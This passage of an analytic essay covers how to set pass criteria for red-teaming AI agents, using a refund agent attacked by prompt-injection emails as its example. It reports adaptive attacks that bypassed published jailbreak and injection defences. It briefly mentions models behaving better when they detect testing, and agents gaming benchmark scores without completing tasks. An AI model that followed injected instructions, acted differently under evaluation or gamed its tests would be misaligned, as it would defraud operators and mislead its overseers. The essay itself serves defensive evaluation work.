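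Conditional criteria remove some of the remaining disagreement. A developer can write at the start that if a model has a certain ability, certain safeguards must be in place before the next stage. The requirement then depends on what the developer discovers, but nobody has to revise it. OpenAI already had such a condition for Critical models, which require safeguards during development. But it required only that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company was still working out stronger security requirements after parts of its research had stopped.

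OpenAI has since moved closer to committing before each step. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on the monitoring improvements they need before crossing each capability threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Eight days later, its chief executive and president proposed industry-wide limits that could evolve as safeguards improve. They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki concedes perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Those who favor revising the bar fear this kind of early commitment to a poor measure.

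### When the original criterion was a mistake

The one-way rule works worst when the original bar was wrong. Suppose the shop's owners also wrote on day one that the agent must never put a postal address in an email, because they wanted to protect other customers. In testing, people often ask where their parcel went, and the agent correctly tells them their own address. The red team reports sixty violations, none of which revealed anything about anyone else.

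Under the rule, the owners' only option is an exception. Microsoft's system requires a team to correct whatever it shipped under an exception, but this product has no fault to correct. The shop would have to keep renewing the exception or remove a useful feature, and its managers would get used to signing exceptions for harmless failures.

The owners therefore need a separate, strict procedure for correcting mistakes, because in launch week any criterion the system has failed can look like a mistake. They should have to use the criterion's written purpose to show that it is wrong, without mentioning the launch date, and ask whether they would make the same change if the agent had passed. The new criterion should protect the same outcome, for instance by forbidding the agent to send anyone an address other than the one on their own account. Somebody outside the team should approve the change,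 and the report should still include the result under the old wording. This procedure works only if the owners wrote down on day one why they wanted each criterion.

A company may want to loosen a bar for reasons other than correcting a mistake. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A rival's release may reduce the extra harm that one more such model could do, but it is not evidence about whether OpenAI's own safeguards work. The argument from unknown capabilities doesn't support such a change, and a company that wants one should have to record it as an exception.

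A criterion that turns out to be unattainable is harder to deal with. The shop required that an unowed refund take 40 hours of skilled work to obtain. Suppose no version of the agent holds out for more than 15. The owners may have picked an unrealistic figure, or they may have picked a sound one and built an agent that they shouldn't launch. They can't tell which from the test results. If they wrote down that the purpose was to make theft unprofitable, they can at least calculate what a thief would earn. At the original cap of 200 dollars, 40 hours of work would earn 5 dollars an hour. If they cut the cap to 20 dollars, 15 hours would earn about 1.33 dollars an hour, so the 15-hour bar with the lower cap would protect the shop's money better than the original did. That holds only for the first refund, though, so the owners would also have to limit how often the same trick can pay before they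 could honestly call the new bar as strict as the old one.

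## The case against using red-team results as a pass mark

Sceptics object to treating a good red-team result as a reason to release a system, whether the team fixed its pass criteria at the start or revised them along the way. They agree that a red team can show that a system fails, and that the system's owner should act on the findings. But a red team may report no serious findings only because the testers were unskilled, short of time or confined to the wrong questions.

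The refund agent's owners could get a clean report by building a secure agent, but also by hiring a tester who has never attacked a language model, giving her only two afternoons, or telling her to leave the order database alone. If the agent ships whenever the report is clean, all of these work equally well, and the weak tests cost less. A manager may cut testing from four weeks to one only to save money, with no intent to cheat, but the test still becomes easier to pass.

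The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on the risks of advanced AI, warns that a red team's failure to identify risks doesn't mean the risks are low. Bugs often escape detection, especially when testers have little access or few resources. The outcome can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get and how many rounds of attack they make. CSET adds that a company's predictions about how its model might do harm determine whom it recruits and which scenarios they try, so the testers may share the company's blind spots. *Security practices in AI development (2025)* connects the "security theater" charge to how easily organisers can adjust an exercise to fit their own idea of safety.

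The number of tries can affect the result as much as who does the testing. In one study, 31 percent of 160 supposedly forbidden requests succeeded against Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model, on a single try. Chouldechova and colleagues made the same requests 50 times each, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. The two studies judged success differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the model would have met a criterion of "fewer than half" in the first study and failed it in the second.

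Some established red-team tests have no pass mark. TIBER-EU is a European framework for testing financial firms with controlled cyberattacks modelled on the methods of real attackers. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU*, "The outcome is not a pass or fail", and the test is meant to show the firm where its defences are strong or weak. This is a useful precedent, but a bank that takes the test is already open for business, whereas the shop has to decide whether to launch.

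### Twelve published defences

The best evidence for the sceptical view is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which retested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. But evaluations in this field typically use fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that have little computing power and are not tailored to the defence being tested. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead used adaptive attacks with ample computing power, and chose for each defence the kind of attack they thought most likely to work.

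| How the defence works | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markings to what the model reads | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, every case tried, 96% |
| Uses a separate program to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
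| Relies on a check that the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every case, 95% |

The tests differed from one defence to another, so these figures don't rank the defences, but they still differ greatly from the earlier results. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2 percent on a fixed set of attacks, against 96 percent here. The success rate can also depend on how much the tester is told about the defence. Against MELON, the automated attack succeeded 76 percent of the time with no information about the defence, and 95 percent of the time with full details of how it worked.

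Nasr and colleagues tested GPT-5 Mini with no added defence and with each of seven defences, on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for AI agents. The benchmark's standard fixed attack never succeeded in any setup. The adaptive search succeeded in between 47 and 81 percent of cases, depending on the setup, and in 75 percent with no added defence. A project that required an attack success rate below 1 percent on the fixed attack would have passed all eight setups and could not have told the best from the worst.

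Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents for 20,000 dollars in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent with up to 800 tries at each. That comparison favours the people, because it counts them as a single attacker and gives the search only one run per scenario. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. Even a company that hired the best of the three would have missed a quarter of the weaknesses that the crowd found.

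Most individual submissions failed. Against MELON, the success rate ranged from 0.0 to 2.4 percent across six model settings, and in three of them it was below the 1 percent limit that the refund agent's owners considered. But participants still found 69 successful attacks on MELON, and an attacker who finds one of them can reuse it, however many other people's attempts failed.

The study has limits. Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have large resources, because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. A defence that their attacks defeat might still cost a refund thief more to break than he could steal. They also left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any untrusted text, because their attack would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They caution that such designs suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation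 of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents (2026)* treats it as an open question whether defences that control an agent's actions can survive a strong attack designed for them, and proposes a test to find out.

Later work has found the same pattern, though less extreme. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment (2026)* reports that, on one small model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7 percent of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8 percent. Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 chosen as vulnerable. *AttriGuard (2026)* reports a defence that did much better. Adaptive attackers with 200 tries per case succeeded in four of 61 cases (6.56 percent) on one model and six (9.84 percent)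 on another. Raising the limit to 500 tries didn't increase the rate on the first model. The defence's own developers ran this test, so outsiders may yet defeat it, as Nasr and colleagues defeated the other twelve, but readers can at least see how hard the attackers tried.

### What passing a fixed set of attacks is worth

Suppose the shop's criterion is that fewer than one in a hundred of its stored hostile emails may lead to a refund that nobody was owed. The agent resists them all and passes, but the shop has learned only that the agent resists those emails. It still knows little about how the agent would handle the attacker most likely to steal from the shop, who reads the agent's replies and adapts his next message.

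The problem gets worse if the developers have used the stored emails to improve the agent, because they may have patched only those wordings. Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Developers can also train on a public test or exploit its scoring. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) cites UC Berkeley research in which systems got near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task.

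A fixed set of attacks is still useful. If the agent fails on an old email, the owners can fix the fault before they pay a skilled tester. The set can also show when a new version has brought back an old fault. But passing it doesn't show how well the agent resists attackers who adapt, so a criterion meant to cover them remains untested.

### Questions that come before the test

Majumdar and colleagues object to pass marks for a different reason. They think a company that waits until a system exists before attacking it "misses the point" of red teaming, which began as a way to challenge plans before anyone acted on them. After the surprise attack of 1973, for example, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against prevailing assumptions. Such a unit produces arguments, which can't be expressed as an attack success rate.

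They want red teams involved in all seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all, whom the solution might harm, and how an adversary could misuse it. During design, it should look at how the parts could interact badly, how users might game the system or trust it too much, and whether the owner can monitor it. After release, the team should watch for changes in the system's behaviour, and at retirement it should ask what happens to the stored data.

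For the refund agent, a red team at inception might ask why a language model should decide refunds when a form on the website could handle most of them. During design, it might ask why the agent needs to read every customer's orders. If the owners act on either question, they may remove a weakness that testers would otherwise have to find in a final test.

Majumdar and colleagues also want the exercise to be collaborative, so people can admit bad assumptions without blame. A pass mark probably makes this harder. An engineer who suspects the order database is exposed has a reason to tell a red team that is there to help, but she has a reason to keep quiet if a finding will delay her launch.

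This is mainly an argument for doing more red teaming and doing it earlier. It doesn't show that the final test should have no pass mark. Majumdar and colleagues themselves compare red teaming to acceptance testing in software, though they add that no amount of testing before release can anticipate every problem. Their framework is a proposal, and no trial has compared projects that followed it with projects that didn't. They acknowledge that it would be difficult to coordinate, and that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI systems that behave unpredictably.

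### A result that can stop a release

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, offers a way to use red-team results without letting a good one settle the matter. A red-team report can reveal unsafe behaviour, he argues, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, whether the company has fixed what it could, and whether it can control the agent after release. He proposes an index that gives an agent a score from 0 to 100 on each of four things:

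- how it behaved in ordinary and adversarial tests
- the quality of its instructions, tools and other working context
- the evidence that it complies with the applicable rules
- the company's arrangements for approving, monitoring and withdrawing it

The index is the geometric mean of the four scores, which with equal weights is the fourth root of their product. A weak score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. An agent that scores 90 on three and 20 on the last has an ordinary average of 72.5 but a geometric mean of about 62. A critical safety failure or a breach of the limits on tool use caps the index below the level needed for release, however good the other scores are. Missing evidence also blocks the release until somebody supplies it.

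Under this scheme, a bad enough red-team result can stop a release, but a good one can't approve it. This makes sense because a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. However, Bousetouane still uses pass marks, since his index has thresholds for each level of readiness, and someone has to choose them. His validation, in simulated healthcare and finance settings, measures whether agents with lower scores fail more often on unseen tests from the same software that produces the index. This doesn't establish whether the index predicts trouble in real use, and Bousetouane works for the company behind the software.

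### The reply: specify the test as well as the result

People who want a pass mark can answer that the problem is criteria that specify only the result. The owners can also specify how many hours the testers get, what experience they need, what they may see and attack, and whether they can adapt. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of every defence in the system, and a criterion could require this.

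Financial regulators already do something similar. The TIBER-EU test has no pass mark, but an authority monitors whether the firm conducts it in the right spirit, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU framework* (2025). The EU rules that require certain financial firms to undergo such tests also set conditions on the testers they hire, including some about previous assignments, according to *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026) from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA. Regulators can therefore set requirements for the strength of a test without requiring a particular result.

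Testers' experience and hours are only rough guides to their strength, as the gap between individuals in the competition shows. Kaur suggests measuring strength directly with a positive control, a system already known to have the kind of fault in question. If the testers can't break that system, their failure to break a new one is very weak evidence that the new one lacks the fault.

A red-team campaign also has to distinguish acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90 percent of unacceptable systems and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it tested a hundred of each, 90 acceptable systems and 10 unacceptable ones would get clean reports, so a clean report would be nine times as likely to come from an acceptable system as from an unacceptable one. If the campaign instead broke 85 percent of acceptable systems, a clean report would be only one and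 a half times as likely to come from an acceptable system. This matters for AI because skilled attackers have so far found a way past every system the AI Security Institute has tested. With unlimited time, they would break acceptable and unacceptable systems alike, so a useful criterion needs a maximum as well as a minimum for the attackers' effort.

Kaur also warns against counting every message in an adaptive campaign as a separate trial. A tester who sends a hundred emails, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires repeating the procedure from the start, for example with a different tester, and carrying nothing over from the first. A positive control can also mislead, because testers may find the known fault but miss an unfamiliar one, or the new model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use.

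The other part of the reply is that managers who refuse to state a criterion still use one. If the shop's managers read eleven findings and decide to launch, they have accepted findings of that number and seriousness. They would presumably have refused to launch if the findings had been bad enough, but they don't know how bad, and the managers of the next project can't apply that limit or argue with it.

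This is a good answer to anyone who would leave the whole decision to judgement on the day. But neither it nor a detailed specification of the test shows that a clean red-team report should be enough to launch. As Nasr and colleagues say, an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". A stronger test makes that failure more informative, but it still doesn't prove that the defence is secure. The reply also leaves the objection from Majumdar and colleagues largely unanswered, because no test of the finished agent can show that the shop should have built it.

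The refund agent's owners could require testers to first obtain a refund from an older version with a known hole. Those who succeeded would then get a full description of the new version's defences and 40 hours each to attack it. If any of them obtained a refund that nobody was owed, the agent would fail. If none did, it would meet this criterion, and the owners would check the others. If none of the testers could break the old version, the exercise would count as neither a pass nor a fail, and the shop would have to find better testers.

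## Which software security practices carry over to AI systems

Software companies have set security requirements before release for more than twenty years, and much of the advice on AI systems borrows from those requirements. How useful that experience is for AI depends partly on how well the requirements worked for software. The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft.

### Whether the requirements worked for software

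Steve Lipner of Microsoft presented the results of the company's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) at a conference in December 2004, and Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, updated them three months later. They counted security bulletins, the notices in which Microsoft announces fixes for products it has already released. Microsoft had published similar counts the year before:

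| Product | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server, then Windows Server 2003 (critical and important bulletins only) | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months either side of Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months either side of Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

Lipner and Howard used somewhat different periods: a year for Windows, 24 months either side of the service pack for SQL Server, and 18 months for Exchange. Naraine (2005), in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*, gives their Windows totals as 62 and 24, a drop of about 61 percent, compared with about 78 percent in the 320-day counts. The newer system's count would have had to rise from 9 to 24 in about the last six weeks of its first year, which is odd, so the two comparisons may not count the same thing.

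According to Epstein (2004), in *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference*, Lipner claimed at the conference that flaws reported by outsiders had dropped by at least 50 percent. He used outsiders' reports because Microsoft doesn't control them and so can't manipulate the count. But the count also depends on how hard outsiders look for flaws. In 2008 the analyst Pete Lindstrom criticized Microsoft for using it as a measure of success. Errata Security (2008), a security firm's blog, ridiculed his objection. Hulme, in *Microsoft's Security Development Life Cycle (SDL) Metrics*, found some of Lindstrom's other explanations for the falling counts dubious and some worth considering, and wanted Microsoft to publish more.

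The comparisons have other weaknesses. Lipner and Howard themselves thought it premature to make conclusive claims from small samples and short periods. Microsoft had to re-rate older bulletins on a newer four-level scale to compare the two Windows systems (Microsoft, *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count*, 2004), and the raters presumably knew which product each bulletin covered. For SQL Server and Exchange, outsiders had already spent many months finding the easier flaws before the service pack came out, so reports might have fallen anyway.

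The figures also provide little evidence on whether setting requirements early helps. Microsoft started its concentrated security work on Windows Server 2003 when the product was already functionally complete, and on SQL Server and Exchange when customers were already using them. The first products to go through the whole process from inception to release came out in November 2005, according to Microsoft (2005). At most, the early counts show that a company can improve a product's security quite late.

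Later figures, also from Microsoft, are mixed. The company issued 72 bulletins in 2002, 51 in 2003 and 45 in 2004, but Microsoft (2011) reports 99 for 2011. However, less than a third of the flaws it fixed in 2011 were critical, for the first time since monthly bulletins began, and there were fewer critical flaws than in any year since 2005. Epstein records that a panel at the 2004 conference answered "No" when an audience member asked whether there was scientific evidence that any process helps with security.

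Evidence from software moderately supports doing a lot of security work before release, but offers much less support for any particular rule about when to write the criteria.

### The work that comes before an attack test

Microsoft's security staff thought threat modelling contributed most. In threat modelling, a team works out how someone might attack each part of a product and what will stop them. Lipner told the conference that a company short of money should spend it on threat modelling and on static analysis, in which a tool searches the source code for known kinds of mistake without running the program.

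Threat modelling carries over to AI fairly easily. The refund agent's owners can list the money, the order records and the mailbox, and work out who could get at each through an email. Static analysis and code review by experienced programmers have no established counterparts for the model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody can scan or read those for a missing check.

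Lipner and Howard used penetration testing as a final check on whether the earlier security work had succeeded, not as a way to achieve security. If it turned up many flaws, they wanted the team to go back and repeat that work. An AI developer has fewer ways to examine a model before anyone attacks it, so more of the evidence about its security has to come from red-teaming, and a weak test leaves a bigger gap in that evidence.

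### Requirements for how much testing to do

Fuzz testing means feeding a program many malformed inputs to see if it breaks. Microsoft's *Phase 4*, its guidance for the testing stage, requires fuzz testing for any code that reads files from untrusted sources. On Windows and Mac, the team must complete at least 500,000 runs for each file reader, including at least 250,000 since the team last found or fixed a flaw that counts under the project's bug bar. On Xbox, the team must complete 100,000 clean runs since the last such flaw. Code that reads network traffic must handle 100,000 malformed packets without error.

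A rule like this sets the amount of testing before anyone sees the results. It also restarts part of the count after each serious flaw, so a team that finds one on run 499,999 can't patch it and stop after one more run.

Code can meet the fuzzing rule and still have flaws. In 2007 Microsoft had to fix a flaw in how Windows Vista handled animated cursors, although it had fuzzed that code "extensively per the SDL requirements", as Howard put it in Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista*. None of the sample files that the tool started from had the feature that triggered the flaw, so another million runs from the same samples might also have missed it. Microsoft changed its tools to vary the files more. Stone (2007), in *SDL Lessons learned from MS07-017*, concludes that software can only be as secure as people know how to make it at the time, so a company also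 needs a plan for responding to new flaws.

The shop could adopt a version of the restart rule. Before launch, its agent would have to handle 2,000 hostile emails without paying a refund that wasn't owed, and the count would restart at zero after any failure or any change to the model or its instructions. In a test copy of the shop, a program can check each refund against the invented orders, so a failure is about as easy to detect as a crash. Failures would be much harder to detect in a chat model that must not give dangerous advice, because somebody has to judge each answer. The shop would still need skilled testers to try adaptive attacks.

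Lipner and Howard suggest another criterion that may suit AI even better. When attackers are busy with the current version of a product, the team can release the new version only after a set period in which nobody reports a flaw that both versions share. The shop could test its new agent against every newly reported attack on the old one, and launch only after a month in which none of them works. The developers can't have tuned the new agent to those attacks, because they finished it before anyone reported them. But a month without a successful attack may only mean that few people were attacking the old agent, so the shop would also have to require a minimum number of new attacks.

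### Levels of assurance and levels of attacker

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, maintains the Application Security Verification Standard for ordinary software. The standard groups security requirements into three increasingly demanding levels, so a team can decide at the start which level its product must meet. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) describes architects and developers using the standard while they design and build, instead of waiting for a penetration test to find problems.

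OWASP modelled its AI standard, AISVS, on its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS). AISVS lists testable requirements for an AI system, from data collection to retirement. Like ASVS, it has three levels, which SourcePulse's *AISVS by OWASP* gives as baseline, standard and high-assurance. In *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, Beard welcomes the first full version as a practical way to verify how companies build and run AI systems. In September 2026, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a separate Agent Control Standard for AI agents.

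Levels work well for requirements that an inspector can verify by examining the system, such as "the agent can read only the signed-in customer's orders". They work less well for requirements such as "the agent resists prompt injection", which also need a defined type and amount of testing that the agent must pass.

Under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, evaluators score an attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it takes. A product evaluated against a higher level of attacker has to withstand attacks with higher scores. The shop's criterion that a skilled tester must need 40 hours to obtain a refund that isn't owed is similar, but it doesn't account for the tester's inside knowledge, access or equipment.

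In 2004, Lipner complained that Common Criteria concentrated on paperwork and on testing security features, which is not where attackers look. The standard's history also contains warnings for anyone writing security levels for AI. It grew partly out of the Orange Book, a US government standard of the 1980s. According to Epstein's notes on a talk by Paul Karger of IBM, the Orange Book had undefined phrases such as "remove obvious flaws". Buyers who didn't need the highest level demanded it anyway. Evaluators' interpretations grew stricter over time, so a product that qualified one year might not qualify the next. The more flexible standards that followed, including Common Criteria, let a vendor get a respectable rating for a product that claimed no security capabilities.

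The Orange Book expected only systems at its upper levels to face attackers who exploit programming mistakes, but by 2004 a panellist thought home users on the internet faced roughly that threat. A company that fixes an attacker level for an AI system should therefore expect to raise it, and probably sooner, because thousands of unskilled people can copy one person's successful attack email.

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (2022) tells organisations to define criteria for their security checks and gather the evidence needed to apply them, but it leaves the content of the criteria to each organisation. NIST added a companion for generative AI in 2024. The advice on criteria works for any kind of system, but it doesn't help the shop decide whether to require 40 hours or 400.

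### The severity table for AI

Microsoft adapted its severity table in stages. The 2019 supplement by Marshall and colleagues lists nine kinds of deliberate attack, including corrupting the training data, copying a model by querying it, and finding out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. It describes the attacks but doesn't rate them. It has no entry for prompt injection, but the closest is "neural net reprogramming", in which a crafted query makes a system perform a task its creator never intended. A team that froze its list in 2019 would have had only a rough description of the refund agent's main weakness.

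The 2023 classification added ratings. Some of those from Microsoft that go beyond prompt injection are:

| What the attacker achieves | Severity |
|---|---|
| Corrupts training so that the model makes bad decisions about other users | Critical |
| Corrupts training, but only the attacker sees the results | Low |
| Copies a model with confidential weights by questioning it | Critical |
| Reconstructs individual records from confidential training data | Important |
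| Learns whether a record was in confidential training data | Moderate |
| Gets the model to reveal another user's confidential input | Important |
| Gets the model to reveal its own operating instructions | Not in scope |

Like the older table, this one bases its ratings on the harm and who suffers it, but its categories can overlap. If a stranger's email gets the refund agent to repeat another customer's message, the shop could classify that as extraction of a user's input, rated important, or as a prompt injection that exposes another user's data without a click, rated critical. The shop should decide which rating applies before the red team finds such a case.

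Security practices are harder to carry over when an attack works only some of the time. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* treats a subtly altered input as a security flaw only if the alteration "consistently" leads to wrong outputs, and counts an attack that infers private information only if the attacker can be confident enough of the answer. Microsoft gives no figure for either. An attack on the refund agent that works one time in fifty isn't consistent in the everyday sense, but a thief who can send emails for free can keep trying until one works.

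Microsoft's *Establish Red Teaming Requirement for New Agent Deployments* also advises organisations to require every new AI agent to pass a red-team scan before it goes into production. The organisation should state in advance which attacks the scan includes, how severe a finding has to be to fail the agent, and who reviews the results. It should test risky agents more thoroughly than safe ones. Microsoft contrasts an internal agent that answers staff questions from a fixed set of documents with a customer-facing agent that can carry out financial transactions, which is roughly what the shop is building. If the scan finds a flaw above the severity threshold, the agent stays out of production until the developers have fixed the flaw and run the scan again.

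This applies the existing release gate to AI systems, and Microsoft again leaves each organisation to set the thresholds. A repeat scan can also miss a problem that the first scan found. Suppose one attack works on the refund agent one time in ten, and the scan tries each attack once. The attack succeeds in the first scan, so the agent fails. If the developers change nothing and scan again, the attack has a 90 percent chance of failing, and they will probably conclude that the problem has gone. With ordinary software, repeating the same test would usually reveal that they had fixed nothing.

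### What the UK asks for at the design stage

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) applies from the point when an organisation is considering an AI system, before it decides to build. The organisation has to document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and how it would reduce them. Developers and the businesses that run the system must then design it to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. They may give it only the permissions it needs on other systems, and they must assess the risk of each permission. If a model can do more than the system requires, such as process images when the business uses it only for text, the developer has to manage the extra risk.

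Much of this would fit any secure software project, but two provisions depart from usual software assumptions. Developers have to tell the businesses that run their systems about threats they "cannot" resolve, and those businesses have to tell their users. The code also warns that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even after an organisation applies its controls. That would be hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2012 rule against releasing a product with any known vulnerability. The code sets no pass mark for resistance to attack, so an organisation that follows it must still write one.

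### How a model failure differs from a software flaw

If a refund program doesn't check whether a customer has already been refunded, a tester can request the same refund twice and get paid twice. She can reproduce the bug for a programmer as often as he likes. After he adds the check, she tries again and the second payment no longer goes through, and they can both read the new line of code and see why.

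An AI agent that handles refunds might approve one because of how a stranger worded an email, then refuse the identical email the next day. The developers can change the agent's instructions, filter incoming mail or retrain the model. Any of these may block that wording but leave many similar ones effective, or may make the agent refuse refunds to honest customers whose parcels really did disappear. Before they can call the failure fixed, the developers have to test variations of the attack, many times each, and check that the agent still does its ordinary work.

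They also have to test again when the model changes. A supplier may retrain the model for reasons unrelated to refunds, and an old weakness can return even if the shop changes nothing. The UK code requires organisations to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use, and recommends that developers log every change to the model's instructions.

These differences are partly a matter of degree. Some ordinary software bugs appear only intermittently, and programmers reintroduce old ones often enough that Microsoft strongly recommends a permanent test for every vulnerability reported in a product. Lipner and Howard also wanted teams to look for root causes when a final review turned up a pattern. But a model's flaws, unlike most software flaws, may not have a good patch. This matters for a criterion such as "no unfixed flaws above this severity", which depends on being able to say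 that a flaw is fixed.

Practices therefore carry over to the model to different degrees:

| Practice | Carries over? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Whole | Add attacks specific to AI |
| NIST's advice to define criteria for security checks | Whole | Nothing, but someone still has to choose the criteria |
| Severity table | Altered | State how often an attack must work to count |
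| Fuzzing quota | Altered | Restart after every change to the model, and add attackers who adapt |
| OWASP verification levels | Altered | Specify the testing for any requirement that an inspector can't settle by looking |
| Common Criteria attacker levels | Altered | Allow for reuse of attacks, and review the levels often |
| Scan before release | Altered | Repeat each attack many times |
| Static analysis of source code | Not at all | |
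| Closing a flaw after one successful retest | Not at all | |

### The software around the model

Apart from the model, the refund agent is ordinary software, including databases, passwords, payment programs and the rules about who may use them, so existing security practices apply to these parts directly. Microsoft likewise classifies the theft of a model's weights through a badly configured storage account as a normal information leak, and alteration of the stored weights as normal tampering.

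Lipner and Howard told designers to assume that flaws would remain in their software, and so to run it with the least privilege necessary and switch off features that few people need. In Microsoft's *Q&A* (2010), Lipner partly credited the company's progress to products that gave attackers fewer openings. This approach suits AI particularly well because designers can be quite sure that a flaw remains in the model.

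The shop can turn it into a criterion. In the day-one design, the model only files refund requests and a separate program pays them. The owners should treat each request as untrusted input, since a stranger's email may have shaped it. Microsoft wrote its fuzzing rule for this kind of input, and the shop could apply it almost unchanged by sending 500,000 malformed or dishonest requests straight to the payment program. The testers would assume an attacker already controlled the model completely, so they wouldn't need to fool it. They would request refunds for orders that don't exist, belong to somebody else or have already been refunded.

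If the program pays any of these, a programmer can reproduce the fault and fix it. Otherwise, the shop has good evidence that a fooled model can't cause those losses, however often strangers fool it. The red team can then spend its time on what the payment program can't check, such as a customer who lies about a parcel the carrier has lost track of, or a reply from the shop's address that sends a customer to a thief's website.

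## How to write a threshold that a test can decide

The model's behaviour varies between tries, so a single failed attack can't show that it meets a security requirement. The team has to write down how often an attack may succeed, or how much work it must take, and avoid wordings that no affordable test could confirm.

### From a policy sentence to a requirement

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards. Most developers already have a usage policy that, for example, forbids using the model for cyberattacks. In the first step, they reword each rule in that policy to state what the safeguards must prevent. The institute also considers it valuable to name the attackers and any assumptions.

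The shop's policy might read, "Customers may not use the agent to claim refunds they are not owed." No test of the agent could show a breach of that rule, because it binds only customers. The matching requirement would read, "Our safeguards must stop anyone who can send email and open an ordinary customer account from obtaining a refund the shop does not owe, assuming nobody has stolen an employee's password." Testers then know what they may use, and the owners know that stolen passwords need a separate defence. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that red teams test against clear product specifications, imitate realistic attackers, and consider the whole system, including its ability to detect and ban people.

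In the second step, developers list their safeguards. Some stop people with access from getting the system to behave harmfully, some keep attackers out, and some keep the other safeguards working over time. For the shop, these could be the payment checks, the customer sign-in and the monthly refresh of the test emails. Developers then gather evidence, some of it produced or assessed by outsiders, and plan regular reassessments. Finally, they decide whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for working through the steps.

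Read literally, "must stop anyone" means that no attack can ever succeed, which no finite test can confirm. The five steps don't supply a number, so the shop still needs to choose an acceptable rate of successful attacks or an amount of attacker effort the system must withstand.

### What a run of clean attempts shows

If every hostile email independently has the same chance *p* of producing an unowed refund, the chance that *n* emails all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 1 percent, 299 emails will all fail slightly less than 5 percent of the time. So if the shop sends 299 emails and pays no unowed refunds, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 percent. To show a rate below 0.1 percent with the same confidence, it needs 2,995 emails that all fail. In general, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate after *n* failed emails and no successes is about 3/*n*, which statisticians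 call the rule of three.

In a test of Anthropic's Opus 5 model as a browser agent, attackers had no success in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios count as independent trials, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3 percent. That is a good result, but it couldn't show that the model met a 1 percent criterion. The shop's 300 stored emails could barely show that, even with no failures, and they would be nearly useless for a stricter criterion. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent would pass all 300 about 74 percent of the time.

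The criterion must also specify whether its limit applies to the observed rate or to the upper bound. If 2 of the 300 emails succeed, the observed rate is 0.67 percent, which is below the 1 percent limit, but the upper bound is about 2.1 percent. The owners can allow one success and still keep the upper bound below 1 percent if they decide before the test to send 473 emails.

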